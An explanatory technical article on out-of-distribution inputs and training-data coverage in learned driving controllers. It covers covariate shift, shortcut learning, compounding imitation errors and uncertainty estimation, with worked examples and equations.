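# Out-of-distribution inputs and training-data coverage in learned driving controllers

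## What is an out-of-distribution input to a driving controller?

A driving controller, or policy, is the program that turns a car's sensor readings into steering, throttle and brake commands. A learned controller is a neural network that learns from recorded examples of driving instead of following rules written by an engineer. The examples come from particular roads, times of day and weather conditions. The training distribution is the range of situations they were drawn from, together with how often each occurs. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is a kind of input that is absent or extremely rare in that distribution.

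*Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal, 2018) gives the example of a network that was trained only on images of highways and then receives an image of a dirt track. The network still returns a steering angle because it can't return anything else. The same image would be ordinary for a network trained on farm roads, so an input is out of distribution only relative to a particular dataset.

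### Learning to steer from examples

An end-to-end controller is a single network that maps camera images to driving commands or a planned path, with no separate modules for perception and planning. The simplest way to train one is imitation. A human or an autopilot drives, a computer logs each camera image with the steering angle at that moment, and the network learns to reproduce the angle from the image.

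The best-known network of this type is NVIDIA's PilotNet, originally called DAVE-2. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes a network with nine layers and about 250,000 adjustable weights. One layer normalises the image, five convolutional layers extract visual features, and three fully connected layers turn those features into a single number, the steering command. During training, the software compares the network's command for an image with the human driver's and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the squared difference. Training minimises the average of this squared difference over the whole training set.

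Coverage is the set of conditions, and combinations of conditions, that the training data contains. By March 2016, NVIDIA's team had gathered about 72 hours of driving for its network, by day and by night, in clear, cloudy, foggy, snowy and rainy weather. A closely related network, the modified PilotNet in *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues, 2019), had much narrower coverage because it was trained in a simulator where every training image showed "clear noon".

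Inputs that combine familiar conditions in a new way are easy to overlook. In *CARLA*, Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) introduced an open-source driving simulator of the same name that lets experimenters set the weather and time of day. They trained controllers in four conditions: clear day, clear sunset, daytime rain and daytime after rain. They held back two others for testing, one of which was soft rain at sunset. The controllers had been trained on rain and on sunset, but never on both together.

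### Two averages of the same loss

Write *x* for an image, *a*(*x*) for the correct command, *f* for the controller and ℓ for the loss, such as the squared difference. Let *p* be the probability density of images in training and *q* their density once the car is in use. Statisticians call an expected loss a risk, and there are two of them here:

$$R_{\text{train}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\,[\ell(f(x), a(x))], \qquad R_{\text{deploy}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\,[\ell(f(x), a(x))]$$

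The two risks use the same controller, correct answers and loss, and differ only in the images. Developers estimate the training risk by averaging the loss over the examples they have. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) calls this average the empirical risk. More examples from *p* make it a more accurate estimate of the training risk, but not an estimate of the other risk.

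Suppose rain makes up 1% of the training images and 20% of the images in deployment, and that the controller's average loss is 0.01 on dry roads and 0.25 in rain. The training risk, which is the figure the developer sees, is 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.25, or about 0.012. The deployment risk is 0.80 × 0.01 + 0.20 × 0.25, or 0.058, nearly five times as large.

There is a repair, which the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira published in 2000. In the form that *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) gives for squared loss, it multiplies each example's loss by the density ratio *r*(*x*) = *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*):

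$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\,[\ell(f(x), a(x))] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\,[r(x)\,\ell(f(x), a(x))]$$

In the example, each rainy image gets a weight of 0.20/0.01 = 20 and each dry one a weight of 0.80/0.99, about 0.81. The weighted average over the training images is 0.058, as it should be. Training on the weighted loss also puts more emphasis on reducing the network's errors on rainy images.

NVIDIA's team did something similar by hand, without estimating any ratio. They added extra frames of curved road to the training set to stop the network from favouring straight driving. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, collected 448 short recordings with a procedure meant to balance left turns, right turns and straight driving. But most of each 30-second clip showed the car approaching or leaving the junction, so left turns made up only 5.9% of the training windows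 and right turns 4.7%. Throughout training, the error on right turns stayed at about twice the error on straight road.

### Rare conditions and missing ones

If the training set contains no rain, the ratio becomes 0.20/0, which is undefined, and there is no rainy image to weight. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) states that any input that can occur in deployment must have had some probability of occurring in training. When an input doesn't meet this requirement, the training set contains no measurement of the loss on it, and the loss can't be calculated from the existing examples. The developer has to get data from somewhere else or assume that what the network learned in dry conditions also applies in rain.

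Even when the requirement holds, a few examples can account for much of the total weight. With 1,000 training images in the example above, the ten rainy ones account for a fifth of it, and one unusual image among them can shift the result. The theory is also weakest when some weights are very large. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), much of the literature assumes that the ratio stays below a fixed bound or is known exactly.

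In practice, a condition can be so rare that it is effectively missing from the training data. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, shows this in a simple model with two regions of inputs, where only data from the second region carries information about the answers there. If a share η of the training samples falls in the second region, the number of samples needed grows as 1/η, and *n* samples achieve almost nothing unless η is at least about 1/*n*. By this standard, a condition that occurs once in a million frames counts as missing from a dataset of ten thousand frames, even though its probability is above zero.

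### When the correct action changes too

We have assumed so far that *a*(*x*) does not change. This assumption defines covariate shift, in which different inputs occur, or inputs occur at different rates, but the correct response to each input stays the same. A wet road is a typical example. It is darker than a dry road and reflects the sky, but the lane is in the same place, and at moderate speed the same steering keeps the car in it.

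Ice can cause a different kind of shift if the controller also sets the speed and its camera cannot distinguish a film of ice from water. The image is the same as on a wet road, but the speed that was correct in the recordings is now too high. Textbooks call this concept shift because the correct output has changed for the same input. Reweighting the recordings would only reinforce the wrong speed. A sensor that could distinguish ice from water, such as one that measures wheel slip, would give the controller different inputs for the two roads and turn the problem back into covariate shift.

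Steering has a milder version of the same difficulty. Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*, point out that a real car's path depends not only on the steering angle but also on the car's dynamics, the road surface and the slope across the road. Later versions of PilotNet therefore output a desired trajectory, and a separate control program works out how to follow it, so the network has to handle only part of the problem.

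### A new appearance or a new situation

Rain and nightfall mostly change how a familiar task looks. Bojarski and colleagues encountered this kind of change at a trade show in Las Vegas in January 2017. They had set up the demonstration course just before Christmas, during an unusual rainy spell, and had recorded training data there. The car drove worse when the sun came out, and it failed to stay in its lanes when the organisers changed the fencing and banners around the track, even though the course had not moved. Quick retraining with the new lighting and objects fixed both problems. This was a favourable case because the network had already learned the correct steering and only had to connect it to new images.

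A fully blocked road is harder because the car has to brake, and perhaps turn round. To train lane following, NVIDIA's original team kept only frames in which the driver was staying in a lane, and the network output only a steering command. To handle a blocked road, the developer needs new demonstrations and a network with more outputs, and more hours of lane keeping in varied weather would provide neither.

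*Fail2Drive* (2026), a benchmark that extends CARLA, divides changes more finely into visual, geometric and behavioural ones. It pairs every altered route with an ordinary one at the same location, so that a drop in performance can be attributed to the alteration. Real conditions do not always fit a single category. Heavy snow, for example, changes how a street looks and also changes the task by hiding the lane markings.

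### Two kinds of doubt, and calibration

A controller that could detect unfamiliar inputs might slow down or hand over to a human. To do this, it would need a measure of uncertainty, which the literature divides into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the situation and would remain even with more data of the same kind. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge, so more data could reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give even odds in both cases, but consulting a dictionary would remove only the uncertainty about the word.

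Driving data is ambiguous when, for example, drivers pass an obstacle in the middle of the road on the left half the time and on the right the other half. More recordings of the same drivers would not change the split. Michelmore and colleagues use this example to show a danger of squared loss. The single steering angle that minimises it is the average of left and right, which aims the car straight at the obstacle. Snow, by contrast, is a source of epistemic uncertainty for a network that was not trained on it, and this is the kind of uncertainty that matters for OOD inputs. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, found that a model of aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot identify examples from outside the training data.

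Whether more data reduces epistemic uncertainty depends on which data is added. In the most extreme version of Young's model, every training sample comes from the first region, and a hidden fair coin toss determines the answer in the second. More samples from the first region don't reduce the uncertainty about the second, but a single sample from the second removes it. Similarly, a million more images taken at noon may be less useful than a few taken after dark. Partly because of problems like this, *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the field has given the two terms too many meanings and should replace them, though they are still the usual terms in work on driving.

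A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the example that of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Calibration is an average over a distribution of inputs, so a model that is calibrated on one distribution may not be calibrated on another. The correction methods in that paper assume that the training, validation and test data share one distribution. Ovadia, Nado and Dillon (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested a large set of classification problems where this assumption fails and found that the traditional corrections applied after training fall short.

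A predictor can also be well calibrated on a region it has no information about. In Young's model, a predictor that gives even odds for the unseen region passes every calibration check when the check is averaged over both results of the hidden toss.

### Tests on recordings and tests at the wheel

An open-loop test runs the controller on recorded data and compares its commands with the recorded ones, so its commands have no effect on the next image. In a closed-loop test, the controller drives on a road or in a simulator, and its actions affect the next image.

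The difference matters because a controller can steer a car out of distribution even in familiar weather. A small steering error puts the car slightly off-centre, where the expert seldom was, and the next error is likely to be larger. Kieto's controller makes 20 decisions a second, or 1,200 a minute, and in the worst case the total error grows with the square of the number of decisions. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, treat this as covariate shift caused by the controller itself. Their analysis also uses the density ratio, here between the states the learner visits and those the expert visited. If that ratio has a finite bound, a simulator and the existing demonstrations are enough to correct for the shift. If the learner reaches states the expert never visited, it may need an expert to demonstrate what to do there. NVIDIA's team used a simpler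 remedy for lane keeping: they added artificially shifted and rotated images, with steering labels that would bring the car back into position within two seconds.

Open-loop scores can miss all of this. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) compared three end-to-end controllers with very similar open-loop errors. For one of them, UniAD, it also measured the error along the path the controller drove in closed loop. That error rose well above the open-loop error as the predictions reached further ahead. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) also notes that open-loop gains often don't carry over to closed-loop safety. So a good score on recorded night driving is weak evidence that a controller can drive at night.

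Because a closed-loop failure on a real road is a crash, much of the research is done in simulators. Besides CARLA, researchers often use the Udacity simulator and VISTA. The Udacity simulator, made by the online-education company, supplies images from three front cameras and limits steering to 25 degrees in either direction. VISTA re-projects real recordings into photorealistic scenes where a controller can steer its own path.

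## Why does narrow training data make a controller wrong, and why can it be confident?

Training only on drives recorded at clear noon does not penalize anything a network would do in rain. Many different weight settings reproduce the recorded steering equally well but can give very different commands on a wet road. The network's design, its random starting weights and other details of the training procedure determine which of these settings training reaches, and none of these factors contains information about rain.

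D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. In the notation used earlier, these predictors form the set

$$\mathcal{F}^* = \{\, f : R_{\text{train}}(f) \le \min_g R_{\text{train}}(g) + \delta \,\}$$

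where δ is a small tolerance. The deployment risk does not appear in this definition, and it can be low for one member of the set and high for another. The usual check can't tell them apart either. Developers hold back a random part of the recordings, as Michelmore and colleagues did with 20% of their 24,496 images, and measure the error on that part. If every recording comes from clear noon, so does every held-out image.

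The problem can arise even when the model has the right form. For example, infections early in an epidemic grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference. A growth rate of 0.2 per day fits both β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2. But in the standard equations, about 30% of the population is ill at the peak in the first case and under 5% in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value of D.

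They found a similar effect in image classifiers. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network for recognising objects in photographs, and changed only the random seed, which determines such things as the starting weights. On ordinary test photographs the copies performed almost identically, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict accuracy on the altered ones, so a developer who kept the copy with the best ordinary score would not necessarily have kept the most robust one.

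However, the copies averaged only 19.7% accuracy on the pixelated photographs, a drop of about 56 points. The differences between copies were small compared with that drop, so random seeds explain why some identically trained networks fail worse than others, but not why they all fail badly. Some of the drop may be unavoidable, since pixelation destroys detail. The rest suggests that training tends to produce the same kind of rule each time.

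### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data from the training distribution but fails when conditions change. In its toy example, a small network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could classify these images by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), and nothing in the images marked shape as the intended rule. The trained network used location, so it did well on new images with the same layout but fell to chance when the layout changed.

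Real photographs contain similar coincidences. Cows usually stand on grass, and a classifier that has learned to detect grass will miss a cow on a beach. Similarly, in a driving dataset recorded at noon, kerbs and barriers could cast sharp shadows along the edge of the road, and a shadow edge may then indicate the lane about as well as a painted line does.

A shortcut is sometimes the best rule for the training data. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors had used to mark suspicious lesions. The ink carried part of the doctors' judgement, so ignoring it would have reduced accuracy. In the shadow-edge case, by contrast, a controller that used only the painted line could score just as well at noon as one that used both. Training could therefore produce the right rule, but the data gives no reason to prefer it.

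More data of the same kind doesn't help if the coincidence holds throughout. Geirhos and colleagues point out that even very large datasets usually contain many opportunities for shortcuts. Changing the data so that a particular shortcut stops working has worked better, for example in reducing image classifiers' reliance on texture, but somebody has to know what the shortcut is.

When several cues predict the label equally well, networks still favour some over others. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), networks trained on such data relied on the cues in a fairly regular order, with colour ahead of orientation, for instance. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) proves, for one type of dataset, that if a single feature separates the classes with a straight boundary, the trained network relies almost entirely on it, even if any number of other features could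 separate them with a curved one. For a steering network, a strong edge or the overall brightness is probably simpler in this sense than the position of a faint lane line.

Researchers disagree about where the preference comes from. Geirhos and colleagues list gradient descent among the causes, along with the architecture, the loss function and the data. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reviews work that found the same preference in untrained networks with random weights.

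Comparing several networks is less likely to reveal errors when they all rely on the same feature. In one dataset from *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), several features were equally simple, and networks with different starting weights came to rely on different ones. In another dataset, one feature was simpler than the rest but noisier. Every network relied on that feature, and they all misclassified the same examples.

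### How small steering errors compound

A shortcut that fails in rain may at first cause a steering error of only a degree or two, but such errors compound in closed loop. The problem is as old as imitation learning, which *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) traces to work by Pomerleau in 1988. The draft textbook *Modern Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning* describes a typical case in which a controller trained by ordinary regression to steer in a racing game soon drove off the road.

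Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on the damage. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it for a drive of *T* decisions, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let *J*(π) be the expected total cost when the controller π drives and *J*(π\*) the cost when the expert drives. Let ε be the probability that the controller's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Then

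$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

Until its first mistake, the controller goes only where the expert would have gone, so the chance that it makes a mistake during the drive is at most *T*ε. After that mistake, the car may be in states the expert never visited, where ε does not limit its error rate. In the worst case, every remaining decision adds a penalty of 1, for a total of at most *T*. Multiplying the chance of a mistake by this total penalty gives *T*²ε.

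Suppose ε is 1 in 10,000 for a controller that makes 1,200 decisions a minute, such as Kieto's. The chance of a mistake within a minute is then at most 12%, but the bound on the extra cost is 144. If mistakes did not affect later inputs, the expected number of mistakes would be only 0.12. Over ten minutes the bound rises to 14,400, which is more than the 12,000 decisions made, so it no longer rules anything out. The bound is informative only when ε is below 1/*T*.

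The quadratic growth can really occur. Ross and colleagues cite a 2006 example from Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from its own previous prediction. One mistake makes the following predictions wrong until another mistake cancels it. With the same ε and *T* as above, the formula for this example gives about 67 wrong predictions in a minute.

A driver who drifts can usually steer back, and Ross and colleagues give another bound for this case. If a single wrong action adds at most *u* to the total cost when the expert takes over afterwards, and ε is measured on the states that the controller itself visits, the extra cost is at most *uT*ε. If recovery takes a second, or 20 decisions, the bound is 2.4 instead of 144. A controller can achieve a low ε on its own states only if it has training data from them, so Ross and colleagues introduced a procedure called DAgger.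 The current controller drives, the expert supplies the correct action for each state it reaches, and the developer retrains the controller on all the data collected so far.

Both bounds count an action as an error unless it matches the expert's exactly. That suits a choice between a few buttons, but a steering angle will almost never match exactly, so ε is close to 1 and the bounds are useless. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that errors can also be much worse when actions are continuous. The paper constructs problems with a smooth, deterministic expert and a stable system, in which small disturbances die out without any intervention. Even so, the closed-loop error of any smooth, deterministic imitator can exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

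The system's response to commands is unknown, and the learner may have too little data to distinguish two possible systems that need different corrections. Any policy that imitates the expert well on the demonstrations will then destabilise one of them. This worst case is rather artificial. In a simulation of such a system, sending no commands eventually did better than every learned policy, because the system settled down by itself.

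Simchowitz and colleagues also identify conditions that limit the growth of errors. One is that the demonstrations spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. NVIDIA's shifted and rotated images serve a similar purpose. Another possible remedy is action chunking, in which the controller commits to a short sequence of commands instead of reacting at every step. This reduced the accumulated error in Simchowitz and colleagues' simulations.

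This assumes that the weather stays the same. Rain can raise ε before the car has drifted. If ε goes from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, a controller that makes 20 decisions a second will make its first mistake after about five seconds on average, instead of more than eight minutes. Recovery examples recorded near the edge of a dry road may not help much in the rain.

### A worked example with two features

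A controller with only two inputs and two weights is small enough to follow from start to finish. Let *x*₁ be the car's lane position, expressed so that the correct steering command is simply *x*₁. Let *x*₂ be the position of a shadow edge on the same scale. The controller outputs

$$f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

At clear noon the shadow runs along the lane, so *x*₂ always equals *x*₁. Write *m* for the average of *x*₁² over the training images. The average squared error is then

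$$L = m\,(w_1 + w_2 - 1)^2$$

In training and on held-out noon images, the error depends only on the sum of the weights, so the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, −2), which each sum to 1, all give zero error.

Gradient descent repeatedly moves each weight against the slope of the loss. The slope is the same for both weights, so with step size η each step is

$$w_1 \leftarrow w_1 - 2\eta m\,(w_1+w_2-1), \qquad w_2 \leftarrow w_2 - 2\eta m\,(w_1+w_2-1)$$

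Subtracting one update from the other shows that *w*₁ − *w*₂ never changes. Adding them shows that the distance of *w*₁ + *w*₂ from 1 is multiplied by 1 − 4η*m* at every step, so it shrinks to zero if η is small enough. If *d* is the starting value of *w*₁ − *w*₂, training ends at

$$w_1 = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{d}{2}, \qquad w_2 = \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{d}{2}$$

A network that starts at (0.02, −0.01) ends at (0.515, 0.485). Any other network that starts near zero also ends close to (0.5, 0.5).

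When it rains, the shadow disappears and *x*₂ becomes 0. The output is then *w*₁*x*₁, about half of what it should be. On a bend that needs 10 degrees of steering, the controller gives about 5. All the networks that started near zero make this error, and their outputs are almost identical.

When a linear model has more weights than the data can determine, gradient descent from zero reaches the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, as *Robust Recovery via Implicit Bias of Discrepant Learning Rates for Double Over-parameterization* (2020) explains. This is why training reaches (0.5, 0.5), where the sum is 0.5, instead of the correct rule (1, 0), where it is 1. Networks with many layers behave less simply. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) finds that in networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, the outcome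 also involves a data-dependent selection step that linear models lack.

*On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* (2024) argues that a well-chosen starting point can lead to a better solution. It does here, since starting at (0.5, −0.5) leads to exactly (1, 0). But to choose that point, the developer would have to know that lane position is reliable and shadows are not.

The example also shows how a controller can come to rely mostly on a shortcut. Suppose the shadow's signal is three times as strong, so that *x*₂ = 3*x*₁ at noon. Gradient descent from zero now ends at (0.1, 0.3), so the shadow supplies nine tenths of the command, although both features still predict the steering perfectly. In rain, the controller steers a tenth as much as it should.

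### What agreement between networks measures

A developer might train several copies and treat disagreement between their outputs as a sign of doubt. If the starting weights are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation *s*, the final *w*₁ has mean 0.5 and variance (*s*² + *s*²)/4 = *s*²/2. The output on the rainy input (1, 0) is *w*₁, so the copies' outputs have a standard deviation of *s*/√2, or about 0.71*s*. The correct output is 1. If *s* is 0.01, the outputs are all close to 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.007. If *s* is 1, the standard deviation is 0.71 and the mean is still 0.5.

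The copies would disagree just as much if their average answer were correct. If the correct command had been the average of *x*₁ and *x*₂, the noon data would be identical, because the two features are equal there, and training would produce the same weights. The copies would still disagree by 0.71*s* on the input (1, 0), but their average answer would be correct.

Young gives the general formula for linear models that fit their training data exactly. The variance between copies on an input *x* is

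$$\alpha^2\,\lVert P_N x\rVert^2$$

where α is the scale of the starting weights (*s* in the example) and *P*ₙ*x* is the part of *x* that lies in directions the training data never covers. For the input (1, 0) that part has a squared length of one half. The correct answer appears nowhere in the formula. In Young's experiments, the measured variance matched it with a median relative error of 1.9%. More noon images would not change the result, because they all lie in the direction that the data already covers.

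Disagreement can still reveal a departure from the noon pattern. In the example, it is zero when *x*₁ and *x*₂ are equal and grows in proportion to the difference between them. But its size also depends on *s*, so an alarm threshold that works for *s* = 1 would never be reached for *s* = 0.01. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, can remove even this signal, because it shrinks *w*₁ − *w*₂ to zero in every copy if training runs long enough.

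*Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald, 2022) extends the analysis to wide neural networks. It traces the variance between trained networks to two effects of their random starting weights. Before training, the networks already differ in their outputs and in how those outputs respond to changes in the weights. In a toy problem, the variance from the first effect rises with distance from the training examples, while the variance from the second depends on the angle to them. Removing either effect changed how well the networks detected unfamiliar inputs, and sometimes improved it. A developer can therefore alter the warning signal by changing how the starting weights are set, without any new information about the road.

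The ResNet-50 copies from D'Amour and colleagues disagreed more on unfamiliar images, but they also often agreed on the same wrong answer. Two copies gave different answers on about 25% of ordinary photographs from a set of 113 object classes, and on 51% of the images in ObjectNet, a test set that shows objects of the same classes in unusual settings. Average accuracy on ObjectNet was only 26%, so two copies can both have been right on at most 26% of the images. Since they agreed on 49%, an average pair gave the same wrong answer on at least 23%.

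### From scores to confidence

A plain regression network such as PilotNet outputs a steering command with no estimate of confidence, so a command of 5 degrees looks the same whether it is correct at noon or half of what is needed in rain.

A classification network does produce something that resembles confidence. Michelmore and colleagues built one by dividing the simulator's range of 50 degrees into 200 intervals of 0.25 degrees. The network computes a score *z* for each interval, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

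$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

With only two options, the probability of the higher-scoring one is 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵍ), where *g* is the gap between the scores. A gap of 2 gives 0.88, and a gap of 4 gives 0.98. With 200 intervals, the gap has to be larger for the same probability. If one interval leads 199 others that are tied, a gap of 8 gives 0.94 and a gap of 16 gives more than 0.9999.

The formula uses only the scores, not how closely the image resembles the training images, so anything that widens the gap between the scores raises the confidence. Suppose a two-feature controller chooses between right and left, and the gap in favour of right is 2*x*₁ + 2*x*₂. (Training from zero again produces equal weights.) A typical noon image is (1, 1), which gives a gap of 4, and the controller chooses right with confidence 0.98. If rain removes the shadow, the input becomes (1, 0) and the confidence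 falls to 0.88, a small and appropriate drop. If the wet road also reflects a bright light on the other side of the lane, the shadow feature may register −3. The input is then (1, −3), the gap is −4, and the controller chooses left with confidence 0.98. The lane position is the same in all three cases, and right is always correct.

Michelmore and colleagues attribute the problem to using a single estimate. A standard network passes one set of scores through the softmax, when it should account for the full range of scores plausible given the data. In the example, many pairs of weights fit the noon data, and some of them would have given the opposite answer in the wet.

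### ReLU networks far from the data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a classifier's confidence can approach 100% on inputs far from its training data. The theorem covers classifiers built from ReLU units and the usual linear, convolutional and pooling layers. For almost any input *x*, if *x* is multiplied by a number α, the softmax probability of one of the classes goes to 1 as α goes to infinity.

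The proof relies on the fact that ReLU units divide the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within each region, every score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. A straight line outward from the origin eventually stays in one region. From there, the difference between any two scores changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the highest score and the others keeps growing. The proof requires only that no two classes have scores with identical slopes in the same region, which Hein and colleagues consider very likely in any normally trained network.

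Temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides all the scores by a constant, doesn't prevent high confidence on inputs far from the training data. If the constant is 10, an input has to be about ten times as far out to reach the same confidence.

The theorem concerns inputs that grow without bound, so it doesn't apply directly to rainy images, as the paper acknowledges. Pixel values are bounded. A picture of a wet road has the same range of pixel values as one of a dry road, and it may lie in a region that also contains training images. The theorem therefore shows that nothing in the architecture forces confidence to drop as inputs move away from the training data, but it doesn't show that a steering network will be overconfident in rain.

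D'Amour and colleagues found more direct evidence that confidence on unfamiliar images can be arbitrary. They trained ten copies of a network that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina, varying only the random starting weights in the last stage of training. Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration curves on the four types of camera in the training data, but clearly different curves on a fifth type that was absent from training. Images from the fifth type had ordinary pixel values, and no test on the familiar cameras would have revealed the difference.

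Hein and colleagues propose training the network to give every class equal probability on noise images. This training lowered the network's confidence on noise and on photographs from unrelated datasets, and the error rate on the original task stayed similar. An image of a rainy road is a harder case because it resembles the training images far more than noise does.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, offer another reply. They keep the trained network but replace the fixed weights of its last layer with a Gaussian distribution that has mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. If φ is the vector of features that the earlier layers compute, the confidence in a two-class problem becomes approximately 1/(1 + *e*^−|*z*|), where

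$$z = \frac{\mu^\top \phi}{\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{\pi}{8}\,\phi^\top \Sigma\, \phi}}$$

The numerator of *z* is the old score gap. As the features grow, the numerator and the square root eventually grow at the same rate, so *z* levels off and the confidence stays below a limit less than 1.

How far the limit falls below 1 depends on Σ. With a single feature and a mean weight of 1, a weight variance of 1 gives a limit of 0.83, but a variance of 0.1 gives a limit of 0.99. A wider prior distribution for the weights lowers the limit, but Kristiadi and colleagues warn that it also lowers confidence on ordinary inputs, where the network is usually right. Their proof covers only two classes, though their experiments suggest that the benefit extends to more. The proof also treats the features as fixed. If the earlier layers turn a snowy road into the same features as a clear one, the network will be equally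 confident on both, however uncertain the last layer's weights are.

The method leaves the boundary between the two classes where it was, so it does not correct the decision. A controller that chose left in wet conditions would still choose left, but with less confidence.

The two-feature steering example has an exact Bayesian solution. Suppose the developer assumes, before seeing any data, that each weight is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation *s*. The noon data fixes the sum of the weights but leaves their difference as uncertain as before. On the rainy input (1, 0), the prediction is 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.71*s*, the same as with the separately trained copies. The correct answer, 1, is well within that uncertainty if *s* is 1, but about 70 standard deviations away if *s* is 0.01.

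## How is a controller's uncertainty computed?

The two-feature controller has an exact Bayesian solution because its output is a weighted sum of two inputs. PilotNet has several non-linear layers and no exact solution, so developers have to approximate. Most of their methods sample several plausible networks and measure how much the outputs differ. Others score how unusual the camera image is, without using the steering command. Conformal prediction uses the controller's past errors to build an interval around each command.

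### Turning sampled networks into a score

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights in place of one fixed set. The developer chooses a prior distribution *p*(*w*), and Bayes' rule combines it with the training data *D* to give a posterior distribution *p*(*w* | *D*). The prediction for an image *x* is an average over the posterior, which in practice means an average over *T* sampled sets of weights:

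$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y \mid x, w_t)$$

The sampling methods differ in where the weights *w*ₜ come from, but they all turn the *T* outputs into a score in the same way. With a regression network, the controller steers by the mean of the outputs and uses the predictive variance as its uncertainty:

$$\text{Var}(y) \approx \frac{1}{\tau} + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \hat{y}_t^2 - \Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \hat{y}_t\Big)^2$$

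The term 1/τ represents noise in the recorded steering and is the same for every image. In the Udacity simulator, Michelmore and colleagues used τ = 0.00328, which adds about 305 to every score and so can't help distinguish a wet road from a dry one. The rest of the formula is the variance of the sampled commands. Some networks also estimate the noise in each image, and the average of those estimates replaces 1/τ.

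A classification network outputs a probability *p*ₜ,꜀ for each steering interval *c*. Write *p̄*꜀ for the average of these probabilities over the *T* networks. The predictive entropy *H* and the mutual information *I* are

$$H = -\sum_c \bar{p}_c \log \bar{p}_c, \qquad I = H - \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \Big(-\sum_c p_{t,c} \log p_{t,c}\Big)$$

Mutual information is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. Take two steering classes, left and right, and four sampled networks:

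| Outputs (left, right) | Predictive entropy | Average entropy of one network | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four give (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Two give (1, 0), two give (0, 1) | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| All four give (0.99, 0.01) | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |

Four outputs of (0.5, 0.5) indicate ambiguity, because every network assigns equal probability to left and right, as with an obstacle that drivers pass on both sides. If two networks assign a probability of 1 to left and the other two assign 1 to right, the split indicates a lack of knowledge, because the training data did not determine which direction is correct.

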